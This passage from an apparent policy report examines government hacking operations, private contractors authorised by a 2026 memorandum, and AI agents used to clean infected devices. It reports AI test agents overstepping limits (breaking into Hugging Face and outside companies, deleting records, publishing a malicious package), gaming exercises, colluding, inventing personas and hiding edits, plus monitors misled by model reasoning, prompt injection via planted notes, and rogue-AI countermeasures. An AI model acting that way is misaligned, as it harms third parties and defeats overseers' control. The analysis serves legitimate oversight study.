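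Playpen offers a rough test. Gizmodo counted about 200 prosecutions, against more than 8,000 hacked computers. The purpose and secrecy were the same for everyone, but the people who went to court to challenge the hacking were those who had been charged. The others also had reasons to stay quiet, since complaining could have meant admitting that they had visited the site. Even so, the comparison suggests that much of the difference depends on who has a reason and a chance to go to court.

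Germany has looser rules than the United States on who can challenge secret surveillance laws. Its Constitutional Court hears complaints from people who are likely enough to be affected, an option with no real equivalent for American router owners. Opponents of North Rhine-Westphalia's hacking law got it struck down this way in 2008.

The lack of lawsuits is therefore weak evidence that owners approve. Polls on other kinds of government access don't settle the matter either. In February 2016 the Pew Research Center found that 51% of Americans thought Apple should help the FBI unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone and 38% thought it shouldn't, but people may feel differently about their own routers. An agency could get better evidence by asking owners, in the notice it already has to send, whether they would have agreed to the clean-up.

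## Using private companies to act for the state

Officials carried out nearly all the operations described so far, though companies often helped them. Avast found the flaw that let French police remove the Retadup worm. Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* describes how companies asked a court in 2020 to authorise a narrow takedown of the TrickBot botnet. In an article for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, Leonard Bailey, a former head of the US Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, counted more than 30 such collaborations since 2020.

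On 12 August 2026 President Trump went further by signing a memorandum that lets companies hack on the government's behalf. This is the closest programme to an agency using an AI agent, because in both cases officials don't choose every step. The administration had changed its position quickly. Soon after it published its cyber strategy in March, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said he wasn't talking about "companies engaging in a cyber offensive campaign", CyberScoop reported.

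### What the memorandum allows

The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) gives the programme two executive directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security. Only private American companies can take part, and they must pass vetting and sign a contract with one of the two departments.

Their targets are foreign groups that commit cyber-enabled crime against Americans and aren't part of a foreign government or wholly directed by one. Officials must assume a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise, so a gang that a government pays or protects but doesn't wholly direct could still be a target.

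The companies may carry out two kinds of operation. In a surveillance operation, a company enters a computer without the owner's permission and collects information while trying to stay undetected. In an effects operation, it manipulates, disrupts or destroys systems or data. Neither definition requires the computer to belong to the criminals. Since criminals often work through other people's routers and servers, a company could easily end up on a third-party computer abroad. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* (2026) points out that the memorandum doesn't explain how officials will weigh harm to shared cloud services or to uninvolved organisations whose systems criminals have hijacked.

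A company can propose an operation, but the directors must review every proposal and give written approval and direction before the company acts. The directors' own departments run the programme, so this approval isn't independent. If an operation is directed at an American, the company must first have any court approval the law requires, so a clean-up of routers in Ohio would presumably still need a warrant. A judge may never review an operation that affects only foreigners' computers.

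The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. These limits still allow a wide range of operations, probably including wiping a small company's accounts.

A company that discovers it has gone beyond its approval must stop, limit what it does with any data it has collected, and immediately notify the programme's coordination centre, which tells the Justice Department. The memorandum gives the examples of unintentionally targeting an American, a computer in the United States or a computer under an American's control. It doesn't require anyone to tell the computer's owner. Jason Kikta, on a panel summarised in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), noted that these protections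 cover accidental but not deliberate targeting of Americans.

The two departments may also require a company to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract. The memorandum leaves this choice to the departments, although some summaries describe the bond as compulsory. It does not reserve the money for people whose computers the company damages.

Many of the remaining rules are secret, including those an owner would want to see if a company mistook their server for a criminal's. Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) mentions a classified annex, and the presidential memorandum requires both the steps for running an operation and the method for checking targets to conform to it.

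### A slow start

The directors had 60 days to write operating procedures, so they were due on 11 October, according to Paul, Weiss' *White House Establishes Program* (2026). Four days later, DiMolfetta's *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (2026) reported that the administration was still staffing the leadership and preparing to enlist companies, and hadn't settled how to pay or protect them. Any procedures written by then had left open the points that companies care about most, and it's unlikely that any company had started work.

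The directors' first status report is due in February 2027. It goes to two White House officials, and the memorandum doesn't require anyone to publish it.

In *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, Bailey (2026) argues that executives at firms large enough to make a difference are unlikely to take on undefined legal and operational risks.

### Does the exception for police cover a contractor?

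The first of those risks is prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Section 1030(f), the Act's exception for government agencies, doesn't mention contractors.

The government seems to argue that the company's work is the agency's own activity. The memorandum describes the operations as part of lawful work "carried out by Federal law enforcement", and Mayer Brown observes that this wording comes from the exception. Aaron Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, also say the memorandum appears to rely on the exception, but that the programme raises novel questions for participants. Six months earlier, in an article with Shoba Pillay summarised in Jenner & Block's *Trump Admin Cyber Strategy Centers Private Sector in Offensive Cyber Operations*, the two lawyers had written more bluntly that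 no federal framework authorised companies to conduct offensive operations. They looked to Congress to close the gap, which it hasn't done.

ComplexDiscovery points out that the memorandum requires companies to obey the Act but defines surveillance as entering computers without authorisation, which the Act forbids. A president can't waive a statute by memorandum, and no court has decided whether the exception covers a private company. Bailey likewise told the Institute for Security and Technology's panel that the memorandum creates no new legal authority.

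The government's reading is plausible for work that officials direct closely. Police with a warrant can hire a locksmith, so the FBI can presumably hire a technician to type a command. The reading becomes less plausible as the company decides more for itself. Bailey says companies are protected only if they follow the government's directions and exercise no discretion.

Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack?* (2026) reads the memorandum as purporting to give companies immunity from federal prosecution. That reading seems to overstate the protection. The memorandum never promises immunity, and it states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government. In practice, a company is protected because the department that approved its operation is unlikely to prosecute it, though a later administration might.

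### When the company becomes an arm of the state

The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, so a repair technician who snoops through a customer's laptop doesn't normally violate it. But it also applies to a private party acting as the government's instrument or agent. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to drug tests that railway companies ran on their own staff, including tests that federal rules permitted but didn't require, because the government had encouraged them.

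The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law lists this as an open question for the programme, but the answer seems almost certain to be yes. The memorandum requires "complete oversight and control" of the companies, which is far more than encouragement. A company that searched an American's computer would therefore need a warrant or a recognised exception, just as the FBI would.

The Fourth Amendment would give foreign owners little protection. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the amendment didn't protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by American agents. Even American owners might struggle to get compensation. In *Correctional Services Corp. v. Malesko* (2001), the Court refused to let people sue private companies for damages directly under the Constitution over work done for the federal government.

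Companies such as internet providers have legal powers to monitor their networks for their own protection. Bailey warned that they lose some of these powers when they act as the government's proxy, because the government could otherwise use those powers to get around the Fourth Amendment.

The more closely officials direct a company's work, the stronger its claim to the exception for police, but the less it can act like an ordinary private business.

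### Who pays for a contractor's mistake?

If an FBI employee broke a dentist's router, the dentist could bring a claim under the Federal Tort Claims Act. If a contractor broke it, the dentist might not be able to, because the Act generally doesn't make the government liable for a contractor's negligence unless officials control the details of the contractor's daily work. The Act also excludes claims that arise in foreign countries, where most of these operations will take place.

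The dentist could sue the company instead. Crowell & Moring sees nothing in the memorandum that shields companies from civil claims, including claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Cooley thinks it is unclear whether a claim under that Act would survive against a participant.

The company would probably argue that it shares the government's immunity. Since *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), contractors have had a defence when the government validly authorised the work and they did it as directed. WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) warns that, despite this defence, state laws and older court-made rules could still leave contractors liable to innocent third parties.

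The dentist therefore has a stronger claim if the company ignored the government's instructions than if it followed them, because the dentist may otherwise have to blame the official who wrote them, and the exception for policy judgements could then defeat the claim. A government could avoid this result by promising in the contract to pay injured owners itself, whoever was at fault.

Companies face risks from criminal defendants and hackers as well as from owners. Crowell & Moring warn that if an operation leads to a trial, defence lawyers may demand the company's code and question its staff. In one Playpen case, prosecutors dropped the charges to avoid a similar disclosure. Criminals may also retaliate, and a small security firm can't count on deterring them. When the FBI disrupted the Flax Typhoon hackers, they flooded its systems with traffic and, according to Crowell & Moring, stopped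 only when they learned they were attacking the FBI.

### Foreign criminal law

A company in Virginia that deletes files from a rented server in Frankfurt may commit an offence under German law, even if the American government approved the deletion, and its employees could face arrest when they travel. Bailey told the panel that the American government can't protect companies from foreign civil or criminal law, and that these companies are "buying a lot of risk without much protection".

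Multinational companies have the most to lose because foreign authorities can reach their offices and staff. Another panellist, Jen Ellis, suggested they might subcontract the work to companies that operate only in the United States, though she wasn't sure the programme would allow it. Subcontracting would put another organisation between the official who approves an operation and the person who carries it out.

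### The case for using companies

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) bases its case on the scale of cyber-enabled crime, to which Americans reported losing more than $20.8 billion in 2025. The administration also thinks companies have skills and capacity the government should use. Uren (2026), in *Trump's Private Hacker Memo Is the Right Idea*, agrees that the programme addresses a real problem and calls it "surprisingly measured".

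The design requires officials to approve each operation in writing and other agencies to check that it won't interfere with their own work. But these checks take time, and speed is one of the main reasons for using companies. Nicholas Leiserson, another member of the panel, thought the design could offer speed or coordination but not both. He was more open to spending heavily on contractors to get more done within a year, but said the administration hadn't shown a budget for it.

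Kikta was harsher, calling it "farcical" to think that companies would be better than the National Security Agency at working out who is behind an attack. That may be unfair to security companies, some of which see far more infected customers than any agency does. But a company can see an infection without knowing who controls it, and an operation against the wrong group's server would harm someone who had no part in the attack.

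### Letters of marque

Congress has been considering another way to use private hackers. The Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act, introduced in July 2026, is named after the commissions that governments once gave private ships to capture enemy vessels. The Constitution lets Congress grant these commissions. Bailey calls an earlier bill the first formal proposal for cyber letters of marque. An older bill, the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act of 2017, would have explicitly authorised some private operations, but it never reached a floor vote.

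cybersect, in *Is this hack-back or cyber letters-of-marque?*, thinks that the August memorandum permits something like a letter of marque, but not fully. The biggest difference is where the authority comes from. A law passed by Congress could say outright that a licensed company doesn't break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which would settle a question the memorandum can't. It would do nothing about foreign law.

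A letter of marque also let a ship's captain choose which enemy vessels to chase, whereas a company under the memorandum needs written approval for each operation. The memorandum is the safer model for an agency worried about harm to bystanders.

Yet the old system gave bystanders more ways to seek redress. A captain had to bring a captured ship before a prize court, where its owner could argue that the capture was unlawful. Under an American law of 1812, captains also had to post bonds of $5,000 or $10,000 to cover damage they did in breach of their instructions. The August memorandum gives the owner of a wrongly targeted server neither a hearing nor a claim on the bond.

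### What carries over to an AI agent

The memorandum doesn't mention AI. It directs the coordination centre to use "automation to streamline Program elements", which seems to mean processing proposals rather than hacking computers. It doesn't bar companies from proposing operations carried out by AI agents, and it gives the directors no guidance on judging such proposals. Crowell & Moring expect agents to make operations more likely to exceed their approved limits, in which case a company could lose its bond before anyone has noticed the mistake.

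Written approval for each operation would suit an agent if it listed the devices and actions it covered, as a warrant for an agent would need to. An approval to "disrupt this group's servers" might be enough for an experienced team that calls an official when it finds something odd, but not for an agent.

Bailey's point about discretion is the hardest to apply to AI agents. A contractor is safest when it makes no choices, but an agency would use an AI agent for its ability to choose its own steps. If an agent run by a company deletes the wrong file, the company can't easily say that it only did what the government told it to do. A list of permitted actions would reduce this problem, though the agent would still decide when to use each one.

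A bond requirement can also apply to AI agents if people put up the money. The bond gives the company that runs the agent a reason to test it and watch it closely. But one million dollars is a small bond. An agent that broke 100,000 routers worth $100 each would do $10 million of damage, and it could do that much faster than a human team. The bond should grow with the number of devices, and device owners should be able to claim from it.

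The duty to stop is harder to apply to AI agents, because it begins only when the company discovers that it has gone beyond what it is allowed to do. Someone must recognise that a computer is American and be willing to report the mistake. An agent may fail to recognise this, or may continue through hundreds of computers before a person reads its logs. As with operations abroad, separate software would have to check each device's location.

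The penalties that deter private companies don't work on an AI agent. A company that breaks the rules can lose its contract, its bond and its reputation, and prosecutors can charge the people responsible. An AI agent has no money or career to lose, and switching it off doesn't compensate anyone. Before the agent starts, the agency must therefore name the people who will answer for what it does and give them the power to stop it.

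## What changes when an AI agent carries out the operation

Fixed commands work best when the infected devices are alike. The FBI's commands for the KV botnet covered only two makes of router and left any others infected. An AI agent could have tried to clean those too. It could check each router's model and firmware, find the malware and write a removal command for that device. An agency could also run hundreds of copies of the agent at once, each on a different router.

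### What AI can already repair

There is good evidence that AI can find and fix flaws in software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to look for security flaws. It shipped an extra 271 fixes in its April release, more than 20 times its monthly average, according to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*. Ho (2026) reviewed the public evidence on the same model in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that its ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

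Mozilla was repairing its own product, though, and its engineers decided which fixes to accept. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* advises companies to treat a newer model's findings as leads that professionals should check. An agent on a stranger's router might not have the source code, and nobody would review each change before it took effect.

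AI can also save investigators time. In July 2026 intruders broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that usually takes days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Staff first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. They then switched to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own computers. This also kept the logs, which contained stolen credentials, inside the company.

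A government agency would probably have the same trouble with safeguards. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards against hacking and is open to everyone, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos. An agency that wants an agent to log in to strangers' routers would presumably need something like Mythos. The fact that the companies had switched off their safeguards is therefore a weaker reason to dismiss this summer's incidents.

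### Agents break into Hugging Face

The intruders at Hugging Face were AI agents that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company gave them hacking exercises to measure their abilities, on computers it meant to keep off the internet. Each exercise required an agent to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden answer. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and nearly all the exercises the agents later discussed with one another were among these.

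The agents, which OpenAI had meant to work separately, left notes for one another in an internal software service and used it to get onto the internet. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had accidentally exposed. Over the next two days agents entered dozens of the company's servers, looking for answers to the exercises.

The agents obtained some private data and credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging, and copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines and replace its credentials, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's security staff noticed on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face made the break-in public.

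The agents gained nothing by it. Most had already found the hidden answer by cheating, but they had read the exercise's published rules and concluded that they also had to show they had used the intended method. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check the method.

Some agents recognised the limit before they crossed it, which is the most troubling detail for anyone considering a clean-up. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another stopped before running code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. Other agents refused to take part, but an agency can't plan an operation on the assumption that its agent will be one of the cautious ones.

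OpenAI found afterwards that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during these exercises could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used with the public version of ChatGPT. It also thinks its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. These results are encouraging for ordinary users, but it is less clear whether they would hold for an agent whose task is to enter other people's devices.

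### Wrong targets and invented identities

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the computers were online because of a misunderstanding with the contractor that built the tests.

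One of these cases closely resembles a clean-up operation that reaches the wrong computer. The contractor had invented a company for Claude to attack, and the invented name matched the web address of a real company. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the invented company, found the real one and broke in. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic said in a later assessment that the model had also deleted records. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

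Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, including one at a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to gain further access. An internal research model broke into another company's application, identified it as real and stopped, but when Anthropic reran the model from the same point, it stopped only about 5% of the time.

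The two organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions. Router owners, similarly, seldom notice when a botnet or the FBI has accessed their devices. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, dating from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had an incident of its own in late July. It had given the agents it was testing internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the 19 came from one agent's sustained activity, so they weren't all independent failures.

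That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented people who pressed the maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it noted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

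The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that the first two disclosures didn't establish an industry pattern. AISI's report came days later. All the agents had been told to hack something, and Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking for a cyberattack. A clean-up falls between these cases because its purpose is benign, but the agent must still enter a device whose owner hasn't agreed.

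In these cases, the agents had tasks they couldn't finish by permitted means. OpenAI's agents were stuck on exercises no model had solved, and Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its target. AISI had misconfigured some runs, so no permitted solution seemed to exist, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the proper instructions. A clean-up agent will often face the same situation, because some routers will have malware that it can't remove with the actions it is allowed to take. It should then leave the router infected, but these agents were bad at leaving a task unfinished.

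### Measuring whether agents stay within scope

Newer models do better in tests. The table gives Anthropic's results for Mythos 5 and several later models. The first two rows come from the assessment Anthropic published in September 2026. The last row comes from its November tests, as reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

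| What the model did | Mythos 5 | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Took a severely harmful action in a simulated hacking exercise with no permitted solution | 82% of runs | Opus 5: 31%; Mythos 5.1: 33% |
| Tried to leave its sandbox during ordinary programming and data tasks | 59% of runs | Opus 5: 15%; Mythos 5.1: 0% |
| Used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox | 39% of scenarios | Opus 5.5: 3.3%; Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |

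A sandbox is a sealed-off computer for running software safely. In the November tests, Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox so that a model could reach things outside it, to see whether it would do so. The results are good evidence of how Claude models respond to an opening they shouldn't use, and the fall from 39% to 3.1% is a large improvement.

The 3.1% rate found in testing is a much weaker guide to what would happen on real routers. There's no reason to expect the same rate there, because testers choose scenarios that give the agent an opportunity to go out of bounds, whereas many home routers may offer none and a badly managed office network may offer dozens. At 3.1%, an agent cleaning up 600 routers would go out of bounds on about 19 of them, but that figure would count a glance at a stray file and the use of a stolen password alike.

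A good result in one test doesn't guarantee a good result in another. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox in the programming tests, but that an outside partner saw it exploit a sandbox flaw to read files it shouldn't have had access to. Anthropic rated that incident as low severity.

Results can also change with small decisions by the developer. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5 and trained only one to accept when a task was impossible. It released the other because employees found it more usable, and now calls leaving out the training a mistake. An agency buying the model could not have known about this choice.

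### A model that suspects a test

Test results are harder to interpret when a model suspects that it is being tested, because it may behave differently in real use. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic thinks this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity for signs that it suspected a test. It found that this suspicion had shaped a choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour tests, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour.

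It isn't clear whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested makes the results look better or worse than its real behaviour. The model might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, in which case the 3.1% is too low, or badly because it thinks nothing is real. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises, the model described at least part of the situation as fake in every run with a severely harmful action. The models were right, so they might have been more careful on the live internet.

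They might, however, have mistaken the live internet for a test, as Mythos 5 did when it published the booby-trapped package. Early in its reasoning, it wrote that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' calendars showed the year 2026. Anthropic suggests that models may lean towards this conclusion because so much of their training takes place in simulations. An agency would have to consider that an agent connected to a dental practice's real router might treat it as part of a test.

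### Instructions planted on the device

Besides misjudging its own limits, an agent can take orders from the wrong person. An AI model receives both its operator's instructions and the contents of files as text. In an attack called prompt injection, someone who controls a file writes text in it that looks like an instruction, and the model may follow it. A fixed command isn't vulnerable because it doesn't interpret what it finds.

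This weakness is especially dangerous in a botnet because the attacker already controls every device the agent will read. If a note on a router said that the authorised procedure includes erasing the storage drive on the same network, an agent that believed it could delete a family's photographs. AISI found that one of its agents had tried to plant hidden instructions for other AI systems, which suggests that attackers wouldn't have to write such notes themselves.

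Models are getting better at resisting these attacks. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5, reports that attacks on the model in coding tests succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better in every such test the company published.

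Even a 0.41% rate would be a concern in a large operation, because the same planted note on 10,000 routers would redirect the agent on about 41 of them. The true rate could be much higher, since an attacker who can use the same model can test the wording in private, or much lower, since an attacker who doesn't expect an AI agent may plant nothing.

The legal problem is scope, which the particularity requirement for warrants is supposed to settle in advance. If text planted by an attacker makes the agent erase a family's drive, a criminal has decided what the state does on that family's network. The judge did not authorise the erasure, and the family would take little comfort from knowing that the officials did not intend it either.

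### One error on many devices

Ten copies of an AI agent run on the same model with the same instructions, so if one makes an error, the others may make it too. In Anthropic's tests, four separate runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same wrong company without communicating with each other. Ten human technicians will also make mistakes, but usually different ones, and one of them may ask a colleague why a device looks odd.

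Agents that do communicate can make this worse. At OpenAI, agents picked up goals as well as information from one another. In the British tests, later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

The risk of an operation depends on whether the agent's failures are independent, as well as on how likely they are. Suppose an agency sends an agent to 600 routers, and the agent has a 1% chance of breaking each one. If the failures are independent, the agency should expect about six broken routers. Now suppose instead that there's a 1% chance of a shared misunderstanding that breaks all 600. The average is still six, but the worst likely outcome is much more serious. The agency can replace six routers by courier, but if 600 break at once, some of the owners will lose a connection they need for something important.

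Fixed commands can repeat an error even more uniformly than agents, because a faulty command does the same damage on every matching device. But engineers can run the command on one of those devices beforehand and see the damage. An agent's error may be triggered by something that exists only in the field, such as a company whose name happens to match.

Using an agent makes it harder to meet legal requirements of foreseeability, such as Canada's rule about effects on third parties. An official can swear that a tested command deletes one file, but an official seeking approval for an agent would have to admit in the affidavit that nobody knows every step it might take, and that the steps could go wrong in many places at once. A judge might still approve the operation, but would be accepting a different kind of risk from the one in the Exchange case.

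### A record without a reason

An agency can log every command an AI agent sends, and many models also write out their reasoning as they work. A reviewer might reasonably consider this a better record than people leave, since technicians seldom write down why they typed a command.

The reasoning an AI agent writes down may not be the real reason for its actions. In July, Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic's main evidence was that Claude had repeatedly written this. Six weeks later Anthropic withdrew the claim, saying it should have avoided such strong statements about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

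Anthropic's researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged the risk of real harm more often but mostly went ahead anyway, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If it had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have changed its behavior more. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

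The explanations can also mislead reviewers. An AI monitor that Anthropic ran over the Mythos 5 transcript flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the activity was harmless. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. A tired human reviewer with 600 logs to read might do no better.

Accountability depends on being able to find out why something happened, whether a court is reviewing how officials carried out a warrant or an owner is suing for negligence over a broken router. If the agent's log shows that it stopped a program at 3.14 a.m. but the recorded reason is unreliable, the owner will struggle to tell whether the fault lay with the official who wrote the instructions, the engineers who tested the agent or the company that trained it. To investigate why its model acted as it did, Anthropic needed its own researchers,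 repeated reruns and an examination of the model's internal activity, and it still describes some of its conclusions as weakly supported.

### People make mistakes too

Human operators also break things, misread addresses and give self-serving explanations. The incidents of 2026 involved several human errors. Anthropic and its contractor didn't realise for months that they had connected test computers to the internet. In late May, OpenAI's staff saw an agent leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July didn't know how serious this was. AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider its policy on internet access as models improved.

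People are also slower than AI agents. Hugging Face's staff needed AI to keep up with the model that breached their systems, and OpenAI argued after the incident that models like these could help defenders repair weaknesses "at machine speed", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). If a botnet is about to shut down a hospital, an agency that requires a technician to handle each router will clean very few of them in time.

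These examples show that people make mistakes, but not how often they would make them in a clean-up. To compare people fairly with agents, an agency would have to give both the same infected devices and count the mistakes. The examples also show people stopping agents. An open-source maintainer stopped AISI's worst case by reading the code and rejecting it, and AISI's staff ended every run within an hour of the first alert, although the agents had been at work for three days by then.

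Speed is a weaker argument for using an agent than it seems, because the agent would usually replace a fixed command rather than a technician at a keyboard. A computer can send such a command to thousands of devices in minutes. In the Exchange case, most of the delay came before the four-day operation, while the FBI waited for owners to act and prepared its commands and warrant application.

AI could shorten that preparation without touching a victim's device. A model could write a removal command for each of forty types of router, and engineers could test all forty in a laboratory before sending anything. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* similarly argues that misuse is much less likely when people receive only a finished product, such as a patch, than when they can steer the model themselves. The case for a live agent then rests on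 the devices that none of the forty commands fits. Nobody has tested anything on those devices, so the agency would be relying most heavily on the agent's judgement there, with the least evidence that it was sound.

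## Sending AI agents to remove a rogue AI

Engineers can write and test a removal command only if the malware stays the same long enough for them to study it. A rogue AI, meaning an AI system outside anyone's control, might change too quickly for that. It could copy itself onto home computers and company servers, alter its files on each one, and keep spreading while officials looked for the owners. If a government should ever send in an AI agent without the owner's consent, it is probably in this situation.

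Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that their AI-driven worm copied itself to an average of about 62% of the 33 deliberately vulnerable machines on an isolated network within seven days. The House of Lords Library notes that experts disagree about when, if ever, there will be a significant risk of an AI escaping and spreading without anyone releasing it. The British government includes loss of control in its register of AI risks, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

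### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

In November 2025, the American research organisation RAND published one of the few studies of using AI against a rogue AI, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer 2025, PE-A4361-1). The paper considers an AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens a catastrophe. It covers only responses that the United States could carry out alone and at short notice, including shutting down the internet and detonating nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground.

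His third option is to use AI tools, and he describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. Vermeer credits the idea to a colleague, Edward Geist, and compares it to malware that secretly mines cryptocurrency, except that the calculations would be useless. The vermin would have to break into new systems and change themselves enough to survive there. Ideally they would also have a kill switch, but Vermeer treats it as optional because stopping the rogue AI might matter more than cleaning up afterwards, and because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

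Vermin, which compete with a rogue AI for processor time, would leave a computer's owner worse off, because the rogue AI would stay and a second program would be using the processor too. Vermin that spread freely could also jam networks, as Welchia, a worm meant to be helpful, did in 2003, and unlike Welchia they might have no end date.

A "hunter/killer AI" would instead track down the rogue AI on each system and remove it. Vermeer sets three conditions for such an AI: it must be able to break into systems and stay there; it must be able to disrupt, contain or destroy an adaptive opponent with a lot of computing power; and it must remain under human control or reliably share human aims.

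Vermeer thinks the first condition is realistic, because the rogue AI would already have shown that such hacking skills exist. He doubts that anyone could meet the other two together, because guardrails strong enough to keep an agent under control could leave it too weak to beat a rogue AI that respects no limits. In 2026, AI agents under test broke into outside organisations' systems, which makes the worry about control harder to dismiss.

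He thinks extra computing power might make up for the guardrails. A government could run its agent on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered devices. But the agent would still have to read what is on a family's laptop and send some of it back to the data centre, over an internet connection that officials might soon shut down.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't work reliably against an AI that had spread worldwide. He finds AI tools more promising than the other two options, but highly speculative. He wants governments to plan and coordinate before a crisis, and above all to prevent one. None of his conditions for the two tools concerns the people who own the computers. That omission is understandable when the alternative is a nuclear detonation, but it leaves officials without guidance for an emergency short of global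 catastrophe.

### Is this a minor measure?

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts responses into three classes by severity. Class 0 is for incidents that don't justify serious restrictions on critical infrastructure. Class 1 includes cutting networks and shutting down groups of data centres. Class 2 means shutting down power and production and accepting catastrophic side effects. The paper lists "deploying countermeasure AI" in Class 0, along with closer monitoring and isolating particular systems.

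Class 0 covers local measures that affect at most one facility, so the placement makes sense for an agent that a developer runs inside its own data centre, but not for one that enters 100,000 homes. Gruetzemacher seems partly aware of this, since a footnote puts Vermeer's tools in Class 1. The problem arises because his classes measure disruption to infrastructure. An agent could search every laptop in Ohio without interrupting anyone's electricity or internet, so the search would rank near the bottom of his scale.

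Searching for a rogue AI would be very intrusive. Gruetzemacher imagines one that splits up its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and hides the pieces on many people's devices until it is safe to reassemble them. Such a piece might look like any other large file. An agent searching for it would have to go through family photographs and business records on devices that showed no sign of trouble.

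Gruetzemacher would rather use a hunter/killer AI later, once officials have contained the rogue AI by cutting off the infrastructure it needs. This weakens the case for acting without consent, because if the rogue AI can no longer spread, there may be time for a judge to read an application and for providers to reach some of the owners. Some urgency would remain, because every day without networks also does harm. But officials would have to reconnect a device before an agent could reach it over the internet, and they could ask the owner's permission first.

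### Who is attacking?

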